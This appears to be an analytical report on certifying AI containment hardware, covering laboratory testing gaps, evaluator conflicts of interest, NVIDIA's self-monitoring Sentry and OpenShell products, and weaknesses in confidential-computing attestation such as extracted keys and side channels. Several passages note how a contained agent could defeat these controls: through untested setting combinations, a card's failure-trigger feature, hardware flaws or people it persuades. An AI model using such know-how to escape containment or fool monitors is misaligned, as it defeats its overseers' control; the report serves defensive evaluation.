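A containment device must stay safe when part of it breaks. For example, if the program that checks an agent's requests crashes, the device should block the traffic rather than let it pass unchecked. To test this, evaluators have to make the program crash. Patel reports that evaluators cannot trigger some failures from outside the product, so they use a special test version from the vendor. This version differs slightly from the one customers receive.

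Patel proposes fixing this by giving the shipped product a supported way to trigger each failure, so that buyers could repeat the tests themselves. On a containment card, however, this feature would need strong protection of its own, because an agent that gained access to it might be able to disable the card.

Evaluators also tend to test a product less thoroughly as a client, when it starts a connection, than as a server, when it receives one. An evaluator can send anything to a server from their own machine, but a client only makes the connections its controls allow. Patel describes having to copy test tools onto the device to get around this. Sentry's gateway probably has to act as both server and client, since it receives the agent's requests and passes them on to the model. A buyer should ask for the test results for each role.

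In profile-based evaluations, the prescribed tests check each requirement separately, and evaluators don't have to test how requirements interact. A product with 20 on-off settings needs 20 tests to try each setting alone, but it has 190 pairs of settings and more than a million possible combinations (2²⁰), too many for any laboratory to test. An agent that tries many unusual sequences of actions may find a harmful combination that the evaluators never saw, so a product with few settings is easier to trust.

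Even when a product works, evaluators can have difficulty documenting that it refused access for the right reason. In Patel's example, an evaluator enters a wrong password on an encrypted login. The evaluator's recording shows an encrypted exchange and a closed connection, but not why the connection closed. The product may have rejected the password, or something unrelated may have failed.

In almost every test of containment, the desired result is that nothing gets out, which can also happen for reasons unrelated to the containment. Suppose an agent tries to reach a forbidden server and gets no answer. The card may have blocked the request, or the server may have been down. Patel recommends that products record the reason for each refusal. A tester can also repeat the attempt with the blocking rule switched off. If the request then succeeds, the rule probably stopped the first attempt. Without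 this comparison, a long list of failed attempts is weak evidence that the containment works.

### What the search for vulnerabilities misses

American evaluators search public sources for known flaws by product or component name. Patel points out that a laboratory cannot look up the flaws in an outdated encryption library if it does not know the product contains that library. The search also misses anything published after the search date. There is no set procedure for finding unreported flaws, so how thoroughly evaluators look for them depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time.

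Patel had less direct experience with vulnerability analysis than with the other classes, but the methodology supports the point about basic attackers. The search is still worthwhile because it catches simple and well-known flaws if the vendor provides a full list of components. For a product like Sentry, that list would include the version of Envoy, the open-source program its gateway builds on. Patel advises vendors whose products face stronger attackers to pay for deeper testing separately. Most containment products would face such attackers.

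### Settings that drift

An administrator can lose the benefit of a certificate without changing any software. The instructions for the evaluated configuration are often in a separate supplement, and Patel writes that administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. Some settings do not survive a restart unless the administrator saves them in a particular way. Administrators also change settings for good reasons, such as to allow a temporary exception, and may forget to change them back.

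Patel's main proposal is a command that reports whether the product is currently in its evaluated configuration. Janovsky and colleagues found that some vendors already supply a tool for this. For containment, the card should send this report over the management network, because a compromised host could fake it. Attestation could give a regulator the same information, but only if the signed statement covers the settings and policies as well as the software.

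### Patching or staying certified

A security patch changes the product's version, and the certificate covers only the old version. The customer must then choose between a certified product with a known flaw and a patched product that isn't certified. Schemes can extend certificates to minor updates, but this usually takes much longer than attackers take to start exploiting a published flaw.

Vendors sometimes openly acknowledge that security updates conflict with certification. Red Hat's *Updating a Common Criteria Compliant JBoss EAP 6.2.2 Installation*, instructions for an older server program, warns that any update invalidates the certification and that skipping security updates is "potentially a serious risk", and leaves the decision to the customer. Red Hat's *Common Criteria*, a page about its operating system, adds that the authorities who approve government systems mostly require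 the updates anyway, knowing that this breaks compliance.

Governments have resolved the conflict between patching and validation in different ways. In the United States, FedRAMP (2025), the programme that reviews cloud services for federal agencies, generally prefers a patched cryptographic module with no known flaws over a validated one that has them. It reasons that many updates do not change the functions that the laboratory tested. A cloud provider may keep the validated version if other measures block the flaw. A provider that follows the updates must submit major new versions for validation within six months.

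The programme's newer rules keep this approach. Under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), even services in the strictest class may use updated versions of a validated module. A note from October 2026 excludes any new algorithms that an update adds, because nobody has validated them in any version.

New Zealand is more cautious about patching its most sensitive equipment. Its government security manual requires agencies to install critical patches within two days on systems classified Confidential or above. But agencies must not patch high assurance products without specific direction from GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency, which assesses each patch itself.

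The right update policy for containment depends on the adversary. A contained agent may be able to read about a new flaw as soon as it is public, so slow patching is dangerous. But if the adversary is the machine's owner, they could use an update to weaken the limit, so a regulator would want an independent check before any new version runs. A product that must resist both needs a check that takes days rather than months.

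Some changes to design and evaluation would ease the conflict. Patel suggests vendors structure products so patches rarely touch the evaluated functions, and state which kinds of update preserve the evaluated configuration. A containment vendor could put the fixed blocking rules in a small core that seldom changes and update the AI classifiers separately. jtsec's *Patch Management in ISO/IEC15408 & ISO/IEC18045* (2019) proposed evaluating how a vendor develops and distributes patches, and whether the product installs them securely. This would give buyers some confidence in later versions, although a vendor with a good process can still release a bad patch.

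Before the American scheme issues a certificate, the vendor must apply any available patch for a known vulnerability found during the evaluation, according to *Crucial updates to vulnerability mitigation* by the evaluation laboratory atsec. A newly certified product should therefore have few known flaws, but the conflict grows as the certificate ages.

### Where the two studies agree and what neither can see

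Patel, like Janovsky and colleagues, finds that the boundary of an evaluation can exclude functions that customers rely on, and that certificates become less reliable as they age. They also agree that outsiders cannot repeat a laboratory's work, because its methods and results are confidential. Their agreement about the boundary is useful because Janovsky and colleagues worked from public documents, while Patel also drew on laboratory experience. Their agreement about ageing adds less, because Patel cites the Masaryk study by Janovsky and colleagues as evidence.

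Like the case reports, neither study can show how much good certification does, because both omit the flaws that vendors fixed during evaluation. Certification may also screen out some weak products, because their vendors give up on passing. The laboratories' records could help to measure both benefits. Both studies also omit unpublished flaws.

A certification scheme could fill part of this gap by planting known flaws in a product, sending copies to several laboratories and counting how many flaws each one finds. For containment hardware, the planted flaws could include a route around the card and a check that lets traffic through when it crashes. A laboratory that missed both would be of little use to a buyer, even if it had a good record of evaluating firewalls.

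## Who evaluates, who pays and who checks the evaluator

Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, while the buyer has to rely on the result. Cambridge researchers argue in two papers that this arrangement lowers standards. If they are right, a certificate for a containment product could provide less assurance than its wording suggests, even when the paperwork is in order.

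### How the vendor's choice could lower standards

*Certification and Evaluation* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2009) starts from the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. A town has 100 cars for sale, 50 good ones worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer about $1,500. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and soon almost every car on the market is a bad one. A certificate can prevent this, but only if good sellers can get one more cheaply than bad sellers can.

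Laboratories that compete for vendors' business may evaluate products less strictly. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, argue that a vendor will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Anderson and Fuloria compare this to school exams in England, where competing companies sell the exams and schools naturally pick the easiest.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all products are sound, that a strict laboratory passes 90% of the sound products and 20% of the weak ones, and that a lenient laboratory passes all of the sound products and 80% of the weak ones. Then 82% of the products the strict laboratory passes are sound (0.45/0.55), compared with 56% for the lenient one (0.50/0.90). Vendors of weak products gain the most from using the lenient laboratory, but vendors of sound products also have a slightly better chance of passing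 there. Buyers would prefer the strict laboratory, but they can't tell which one it is because the detailed reports are confidential.

The vendor also decides what to submit for evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues write that economic pressure leads to certification of "what is most expedient". For example, the evaluation of IBM's 4758, a device that guarded banks' cryptographic keys, did not cover the banking software that ran on it. The 4758 was the first product to reach Level 4 of FIPS 140, the highest level, but researchers then extracted keys through that software. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers had not known that the certificate left the software out.

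A vendor would have more reason to choose a strict laboratory if it paid for the damage when its product failed. Economists call it moral hazard when the party that guards a system doesn't bear the losses from its failure. Anderson and Fuloria give the example of British banks, which used security claims about chip-and-PIN cards to blame customers for fraud. Card fraud rose by half in the three years after the banks introduced the cards. The increase fits the theory, but criminals may have had other reasons to turn to card fraud in those years.

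An agent that escapes containment may damage the systems of a company that had no part in choosing the containment product, so the loss may fall on neither the vendor nor the buyer. The buyer may mainly want proof that it took reasonable care. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI developers, lists such proof among the benefits of an audit for companies that use AI. A buyer with this motive needs a respectable certificate and gains little from a strict evaluation.

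### What is documented and what is inferred

The evidence for the argument is strong at the start and gets weaker with each step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory | The normal practice in both schemes |
| Buyers cannot read the detailed report | Normal practice, and the banks' refusal to release the payment terminal report |
| Strict laboratories lose business | Complaints from laboratories, which Murdoch and colleagues relay without names or figures |
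| Authorities avoid punishing laboratories | One dispute from the 1990s, and no revoked licence known to the Cambridge researchers |
| Vendors of weak products seek certificates more than others | A study of website seals, not of hardware |
| Lenient laboratories pass worse products | Inference only |

Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* covers website seals, including one from TRUSTe, an industry scheme that certified websites as trustworthy. According to lecture slides by Moore, in *Economics*, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal distributed spam or malicious software, compared with 2.5% of all sites. Edelman also found that a stricter scheme, BBBOnline, had some positive value. This suggests that certification backfires when it is easy to get, so buyers should worry more about an easily obtained badge for "safe agents" than about a demanding hardware evaluation.

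The market may not punish a vendor whose certified products turn out to be weak. Anderson and Fuloria report that Oracle had several products evaluated under Common Criteria and advertised them as "unbreakable". Researchers soon found vulnerabilities, but senior Oracle staff considered the campaign a great success for sales.

Certificates name the laboratory, so researchers could test the last step in the table by comparing how many flaws later emerged in the products each laboratory evaluated. They would have to allow for laboratories' specialties, since one that examines mostly smartcards will have a different record from one that examines firewalls.

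Laboratories can also miss flaws for reasons other than leniency. Even a fully independent laboratory might have missed the flaw behind EUCLEAK, which took a new type of attack to find.

Anderson co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, funded Fuloria's research, and the paper he wrote with Anderson advises against imposing Common Criteria on that industry. However, NIST, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, has also acknowledged that laboratories have conflicts of interest.

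### How well the safeguards work

Laboratories need accreditation, usually under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competence and impartiality. An accreditation body checks a laboratory's staff, methods and records, which makes gross incompetence less likely, but it doesn't repeat the laboratory's work on each product.

The certification scheme's reviewers can send a report back if evidence is missing, and they don't depend on the vendor for future business as a laboratory does. But they work mainly from the laboratory's written report, so they can't easily notice an attack that the evaluators never considered. That is why their review did not stop ROCA. The payment terminals never went through this review.

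Vendors often hire consultants to prepare for an evaluation, and Patel writes that a consultant may aim for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate. A firm that both wrote the security target and judged it would be checking its own work. Separating the two jobs removes this conflict, but the consultant still works for the vendor, and the laboratory still has to accept the scope it receives.

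Countries that recognise each other's certificates also assess each other's schemes. These assessments could expose a scheme that approves reports without reading them, but they are a weak check on any one evaluation, and governments may not want to use them. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours at the wheel, were insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French then wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. To keep objecting, the British government would have had to challenge a laboratory it had licensed and cast doubt on the whole system, so it let the French proposal through.

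The last safeguard is the threat that a laboratory will lose its licence. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had lost one, even after flaws emerged in products it had passed. Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none in 2012. A laboratory could have left the business quietly under pressure, but that would do little to deter others if they didn't hear about it.

### Laboratories that lost recognition

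Electronic devices must be tested at a laboratory recognised by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they go on sale in the United States, mainly to show that they don't cause radio interference. The FCC withdraws recognition from some laboratories. These laboratories don't evaluate security, but their incentives are similar to those of security evaluators, because the vendor needs a pass and the laboratory needs work.

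In May 2025 the FCC adopted rules against recognising laboratories that a foreign adversary's government owns or controls. When the rules took effect that September, the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories with links to the Chinese government. By June 2026 it had refused or withdrawn recognition in 23 cases, according to an FCC announcement.

The FCC's rules concern ownership, so it doesn't have to show that a laboratory did bad work. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) describes a case from November in which a Chinese state company owned 15% of a Shenzhen laboratory, over the 10% limit. The laboratory replied that its majority owner, a subsidiary of the Swiss testing company SGS, appointed seven of the ten directors and chose the general manager, but the FCC still withdrew recognition. A fixed limit is easy to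 enforce, but it wouldn't address the main conflict of interest in Common Criteria, which comes from fees.

Two other FCC cases do concern the quality of the work. The FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (June 2026) accuses SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, of using the same test data for different products. The FCC counted 33 false or incorrect reports from SLG-CPC, which had supported about 300 applications. SLG-CPC didn't dispute the first examples and identified 21 more affected products itself. It blamed poor review by its staff.

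In July the FCC issued an order with the same title against Shenzhen STS, a laboratory it had recognised since 2017. The laboratory had supported about 4,100 applications. The FCC counted at least 40 suspect reports, including a group in which the reports for a smartphone and a Bluetooth tool for diagnosing car faults contained identical data. The laboratory blamed careless use of report templates and a growing workload. The FCC's findings in both cases were tentative, and it gave each laboratory 35 days to respond.

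The same American body had accredited both laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, so accreditation evidently did not prevent the copying. The FCC could detect the copying because it receives the reports and can compare them. A Common Criteria scheme could make the same comparison across its own laboratories' reports, but outsiders can't. Copying is also unusually easy to prove, whereas a laboratory that stopped looking for vulnerabilities too early would leave no such trace.

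Withdrawing a laboratory's recognition takes months even in a clear case. The FCC notified the SGS laboratory in May 2026 and withdrew its recognition on 13 November. It still accepts tests the laboratory performed before that date. For CVC's laboratory in Shenzhen, the process lasted from September 2025 to February 2026, ending about two months before the recognition was due to expire.

Removing many laboratories at once would also create a shortage. On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted to stop recognising all laboratories in China and other countries that don't accept American ones, from December 2028. According to the FCC chair, laboratories in China tested 82% of electronics in 2025 and those in the United States about 4% (*FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). China's commerce ministry predicted higher costs and slower deliveries (Xinhua, 2026, *China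 urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions...*). The ministry has an interest in saying so, but with such figures it's hard to see how prices could stay the same. The risk of a shortage may also help explain why Common Criteria schemes hesitate to remove laboratories, since few can attack a chip at the highest grade.

### Other ways to choose and pay

The current system is already slow and expensive. According to Patel, a Common Criteria evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years. Any alternative should be compared with that cost and timeline.

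**Government evaluation** came first. Under the Orange Book, the American standard that preceded Common Criteria, engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated products themselves. This followed the Ware Report of 1970, which recommended that experts test a system on behalf of the authority responsible for running it. That arrangement gave the evaluator good reason to be strict. But a vendor needed a government sponsor to have a product evaluated, and an evaluation often took two to three years, so certified products were always well behind the rest of the market. NVIDIA published its second reference design for agent safety 23 days after the first, and a three-year evaluation would be of little use for products that change so quickly.

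**Assigning the laboratory** would mean that the vendor still pays the fee but no longer chooses who tests its product. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory, or the type and level of certification, where other people have to rely on the result. A laboratory would then lose no business by failing a product. The fee would presumably stay about the same, but a vendor might have to wait for a busy laboratory. A regulator would need the legal power to assign laboratories, and it would have to check that guaranteed work didn't make them careless. In May, the FCC (2026) chose a milder measure that leaves the choice with the vendor but offers faster review to products tested in the United States or in certain partner countries.

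Anderson and Fuloria recommend **buyer-led testing** for industrial control systems, because the owners of power stations and refineries bear the loss if a system fails. The oil company Shell agreed to push for certification by the testing firm Wurldtech in its contracts with suppliers. However, Wurldtech advertised its certificates to buyers as a "NO cost effort", which suggests that the vendors still paid. Buyers who want full control of the testing would have to pay for it themselves. Ten buyers could split a $500,000 evaluation for $50,000 each, but each would be better off if the other nine paid. They would also need the vendor's design documents, which it could refuse to hand over. If buyers couldn't agree on one scheme, a vendor might have to pass several, as ABB did when it had the same controller certified by both Wurldtech and a competitor.

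**Pooled fees** would stop each vendor from paying its own evaluator directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Evaluators would have a steadier income than they get from philanthropy. But if the companies also controlled the fund, they could withhold money from an evaluator they all found too strict. Pooling would help even less with containment hardware if one vendor supplied most of the market, because most of the money would then come from that vendor.

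Insurers could also pay for evaluation. Underwriters' Laboratories, founded in 1894, began by testing fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry, which had to pay when this equipment failed. But its later standard for high-security locks covered picking and left out bumping, a simple technique that opened most such locks on the market. Anderson and Fuloria say that the vendors had in effect written the standard. Insurers have less reason to pay for AI tests because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, some exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether.

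### Independence conditions for AI auditors

The most detailed conditions so far are in *Frontier AI Auditing*. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, Brundage and colleagues at 27 other institutions wrote it, and former OpenAI staff founded a related organisation, Averi, to set standards for AI audits. The paper is about companies that develop AI models, but most of its conditions would suit the evaluator of a containment product equally well:

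- Lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and everyone else involved discloses theirs.
- The audit firm doesn't depend on any one client for a material part of its revenue.
- It keeps auditing strictly apart from consulting.
- Its pay doesn't depend on the result.
- Staff who move between auditor and client wait for a cooling-off period.
- Public registers list financial and advisory ties.

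Some of these also appear in AEF-1, which the paper calls the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

The revenue condition is hard to meet because there are few frontier AI developers. Other professions typically cap one client's share of a firm's annual fees at 10% or 15%. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least ten clients under a 10% cap and seven under a 15% cap. The paper accepts that AI may need a higher cap, or auditors who also do other work. A hardware laboratory that evaluates firewalls and smartcards would meet the cap more easily, as long as the containment vendor isn't already one of its biggest clients.

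Experts are also scarce, and many of them used to work for AI companies or own shares in them. The paper suggests that recent employees could work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it.

These conditions still let the company choose its auditor. The paper notes that an auditor paid a fixed fee may hope for more work next year, and calls for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents AI companies, takes a looser position. It supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which seems to let developers decide when to use them. It says these assessments can add "methodological independence", but that concerns how the evaluator works, not who pays.

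### Who could evaluate a containment product now

No single kind of organisation has the skills, the access and the independence.

| Evaluator | Advantages | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited hardware laboratory | Knows how to attack chips; sees confidential designs | Usually works for the vendor; has no protection profile for AI containment |
| Government AI institute | Experience with advanced AI systems; doesn't need the vendor's business | May lack hardware specialists; chooses its own priorities |
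| Specialist AI evaluator | Knows how agents misbehave | Often gets only public access; may depend on a few AI companies |
| University researchers | Free to publish; found many of the flaws in certified chips | Usually lack design documents and have to obtain the equipment |
| Large customer | Tests the real installation; may bear losses | May rely on the same vendor for scarce AI chips; may not publish |

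Government institutes have the best record of independent work on AI itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. But testing a network card against a hostile host requires different skills from testing models.

The most realistic evaluator is probably a team. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole result and hires specialists for the parts. For containment, a hardware laboratory could attack the card, and an AI evaluator could try to get agents past it. The lead auditor would need to see both sets of findings, because an agent may be able to use a hardware flaw that looks harmless by itself.

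A buyer can pay a security firm, without the vendor's agreement, to check the containment card installed at its own site, including the policies and the management network. The firm would work for the party that relies on the result. The Ware Report distinguished certifying a design from certifying an installation, which means checking that the safeguards are present and working at a particular site. Murdoch and colleagues point out that Common Criteria and FIPS 140 cover only the design.

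### A vendor that monitors its own platform

NVIDIA makes the processor that runs the agent's software, the OpenShell sandbox that confines it, and the Sentry system that watches both. In its September announcement, NVIDIA calls Sentry an "independent watchdog". The title of Schilling's German news report on the October design, *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* (2026), means "NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA".

Sentry can be technically independent of the host, and it is often independent of the agent too, since another company may have trained the model. NVIDIA's description is fair in these respects. Its comparison of agent safety to the web, which became safer when browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages, is less apt. Browser makers did not write most of those pages, whereas NVIDIA wrote both the sandbox and the system meant to catch the sandbox's failures. NVIDIA also makes its own AI models, called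 Nemotron.

NVIDIA has some reason to play down any flaw that Sentry reveals in OpenShell, because both are NVIDIA products. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers a company's internal audit department too close to the company to give credible assurance by itself, and the same reasoning applies here. The two products may also share weaknesses. For example, someone who stole NVIDIA's software signing keys might be able to tamper with both.

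Using a single vendor has some advantages. NVIDIA knows exactly how its processors and cards work together, and an outside company might find it harder to build a monitor with as much visibility. OpenShell is also open source, so outsiders can look for flaws without NVIDIA's permission.

Buyers can add some independent safeguards themselves. They can copy Sentry's records to a system from another supplier, so that evidence of a failure isn't held only in NVIDIA's software. They can also put another manufacturer's firewall behind the card, with a short list of permitted destinations. Even without any AI-specific features, the firewall could block connections to any other address if Sentry and OpenShell failed together.

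## Confidential computing in AI servers: what the vendors protect against

A buyer who doubts a laboratory's report can ask for evidence from the server itself. With confidential computing, the hardware signs a new attestation of its state whenever the buyer requests one, so the buyer doesn't have to rely on an evaluation from years earlier. But the attestation can be trusted only while the signing keys stay secret, and in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain some of these keys. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks were outside their threat models.

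### The chain of trust

A buyer has to trust two kinds of chip in an AI server: the processor, which runs the operating system and ordinary programs, and the graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the AI calculations. On the processor, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's GPUs can extend this protected area, but a GPU "on its own is not a complete" protected environment (Intel, 2026). The virtual machine has to check the GPU, exchange keys with it and send it encrypted data.

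Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a white paper from NVIDIA, describes how the check on the GPU works:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the chip and destroys all other copies. It certifies the matching public key.
2. At each full reset, the chip generates another key, the attestation key, and uses its identity key to certify it.
3. The buyer's software sends the GPU a new random number. The GPU puts this number in a report on its hardware and software and signs the report with the attestation key. The number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
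4. NVIDIA's verification service checks the signature, traces the certificates back to NVIDIA and makes sure that none has been revoked. It then compares the report with NVIDIA's reference measurements for that GPU model and driver version.

The processor needs its own attestation. Intel runs a service that verifies the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns one combined result. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns no result. It can instead check the GPU with a local verifier, but the verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference measurements and revocation data. On a site with no outside connection, the revocation data may be out of date.

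NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs its firmware, certifies its keys and publishes the measurements that count as correct. A spring 2026 essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk argues for verifiers independent of the cloud provider, because customers must still trust a provider that checks its own machines. Intel's verification service is independent of the cloud provider, but its results still depend on the chip makers.

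Outsiders can check only part of this chain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design of NVIDIA's system from patents, public documents and experiments, because most of its components are closed. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on which of two small processors inside the GPU handles attestation. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But if specialists at IBM and Ohio State University could not settle the question, an ordinary buyer probably cannot check the design.

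### What a valid attestation establishes

A buyer can draw some conclusions from a valid attestation by itself, but most of the useful ones also depend on the keys.

| Conclusion | Does a valid attestation support it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody signed it with keys that the chip makers certified | Yes |
| The signature came from a genuine chip in confidential mode | Only if the keys are still secret |
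| The server loaded the approved firmware and software | Only if the keys are still secret |
| The host cannot read the model or the data | Only if the keys are still secret and the isolation works |
| The approved software has no flaws | No |
| The server is in a particular building | No |
| The owner has no other servers doing forbidden work | No |

A stolen key remains usable until the vendor learns of the theft and revokes it, because certificates may not expire soon enough to help. In Intel's sample result for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the certificates used to verify the GPU's report expire on 31 December 9999. Vendors can also be slow to withdraw trust. SGX.Fail, which Unmitigated Risk cites, found in 2022 that vulnerable machines using an older Intel technology kept their trusted status for months after the vulnerabilities were disclosed.

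Anything built on attestation is vulnerable to a stolen key. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites several projects that use protected hardware to certify a model's performance, fairness or safety scores. Someone with a stolen key might be able to certify scores for a test that never took place.

### The 2025 findings and the vendors' replies

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that used physical access to defeat these protections on Intel and AMD servers. With TEE.fail, researchers extracted attestation keys from the newest versions of the protections. NVIDIA's GPUs rely on the processor to establish trust, so this also made the GPUs' attestations untrustworthy, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

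Intel responded to the research on 28 October in *TEE.fail* (2025), writing that it "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for physical attacks of this type. The same day, AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same reason for not fixing a separate problem.

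In their defence, both companies had already excluded these attacks from what they claimed to protect against. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a review of the field, also lists hardware attacks as outside the usual attacker model for confidential computing.

Vendors can fix flaws that their threat models exclude. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD describes a flaw that required physical access and was outside its threat model, but which it fixed in December 2025 as "defense-in-depth". That flaw was in firmware, which is probably much easier to change than the way a processor encrypts memory. Vendors also have a commercial reason to exclude physical attacks. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers have aimed for very little loss of speed, even when that meant weaker resistance to physical attack.

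The exclusions also cover some attacks that need no physical access. The 2026 study *TDXRay* used software on the host to reconstruct users' prompts to a language model word for word from encrypted virtual machines on Intel processors, without breaking the encryption, Unmitigated Risk reports. In its notice on *TDXRay*, AMD classed all the techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and advised software developers to write code that leaks less. A buyer should therefore not assume that a product protects against every software attack just because its vendor lists only physical attacks as exclusions.

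### How vendors and resellers describe the products

Customers often read a much broader promise. In *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, a 2023 post that is still online, NVIDIA writes that the technology blocks access by infrastructure owners "or anyone with physical access to the servers". Vast.ai, which rents out GPUs, makes the same promise on a web page titled *Absolute Security with NVIDIA Confidential Computing*.

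Such claims can also reach official-looking guidance. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of an AI security guide from the American research institute RAND, repeats a digital-asset storage company's statement that hardware enclaves "are tamper-proof against physical access". It names the company but adds no warning, so a procurement officer could easily take the statement as RAND's own judgement.

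NVIDIA's technical documents are more careful, but they don't fit well with Intel's and AMD's replies. In August 2025, two months before TEE.fail, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal. It explained that devices tapping the server's internal connections, including the one to its memory, should not be able to leak data or code. It excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks and denial of service.

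NVIDIA can encrypt the traffic that enters and leaves its GPU, but Nertney and Mandakolathur rely on Intel and AMD to protect the host's memory. NVIDIA's goal for the whole system therefore depends on protection against this type of attack, which both companies exclude. A buyer who read only NVIDIA's white paper would reasonably expect protection against attacks like those of 2025.

Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the adversary has physical access to the host, can access its memory and can even remove the GPUs. The model excludes some physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe inside. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) rejects the vendors' defence altogether and argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Schneier is right about much of the marketing, but not about AMD's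 published threat model.

### Whether guarded data centres supply the missing protection

On its documentation page for confidential containers, NVIDIA promises "absolute IP protection from the host" but excludes most physical attacks. It advises customers to keep the servers in physically secure data centres, arguing that guards, locked racks and vetted technicians can stop the attacks that the chips can't.

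Confidential computing is a good defence against remote attackers. A hacker in another country cannot physically tamper with the server, and neither can a contained AI agent unless it persuades or pays a person to help. For a company that rents GPUs from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers, the remaining risk from physical attack is probably small.

The defence is weaker when the buyer doesn't trust the provider. Vendors sell confidential computing as a way to keep data from the cloud provider, but the provider employs the guards and technicians. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* acknowledges that customers must still trust cloud providers to protect the hardware. Confidential computing is still valuable because it makes theft harder and riskier. An administrator who wants to steal a model has to enter the building and tamper with a machine instead of copying the model from a desk.

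Guarding one building is also not enough if the verifier accepts attestations from machines elsewhere. Suppose it accepts any of a million genuine processors, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of having its key extracted in a given year. The chance that at least one key leaks that year is then about 63% (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000). If the verifier accepted only 1,000 known processors, it would be about 0.1%. A buyer should therefore ask for a list identifying each processor and GPU in the guarded building, and reject attestations from any others.

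NVIDIA also markets the technology for buildings that the customer controls, and has published a reference architecture for running AI companies' proprietary models on customers' own premises, among other places. NVIDIA concludes that "the model is secure" from the infrastructure, the owner of the data and the platform's operator. Yet in the architecture's *Trust & Threat Model*, NVIDIA lists side channels (indirect leaks of the kind TDXRay exploited) and physical attack among the things it doesn't cover. The building's guards don't fill that gap if the customer wants to steal the model, because they work for the customer.

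### When the owner is the adversary

Regulators and treaty inspectors face the same difficulty, often with more at stake, because they would use attestation to check what an AI developer or government does with its own machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that secretly evading such controls could bring large economic or military advantages, so owners may have strong reasons to tamper.

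Vendors once designed for an adversary who owns the computer. According to Unmitigated Risk, Intel built SGX, its first confidential computing technology, partly to protect films and other copyrighted content from the computer's owner. But a stolen film key is worth far less than a secret training run, and Intel withdrew SGX from consumer processors in 2021. By then, cloud companies had adopted the technology for shared servers, where the attackers and the stakes were different.

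Petrie and Aarne distinguish four uses of hardware guarantees: domestic oversight, verifying a treaty, enforcing a treaty, and protecting a developer's models from theft. They consider physical tampering, firmware flaws, factory-installed back doors, hidden changes to how chips connect, and theft of the keys that authorise devices. How serious each threat is depends on the use. For example, a domestic regulator can fine a company or search its premises, but treaty inspectors may have no such power over a government.

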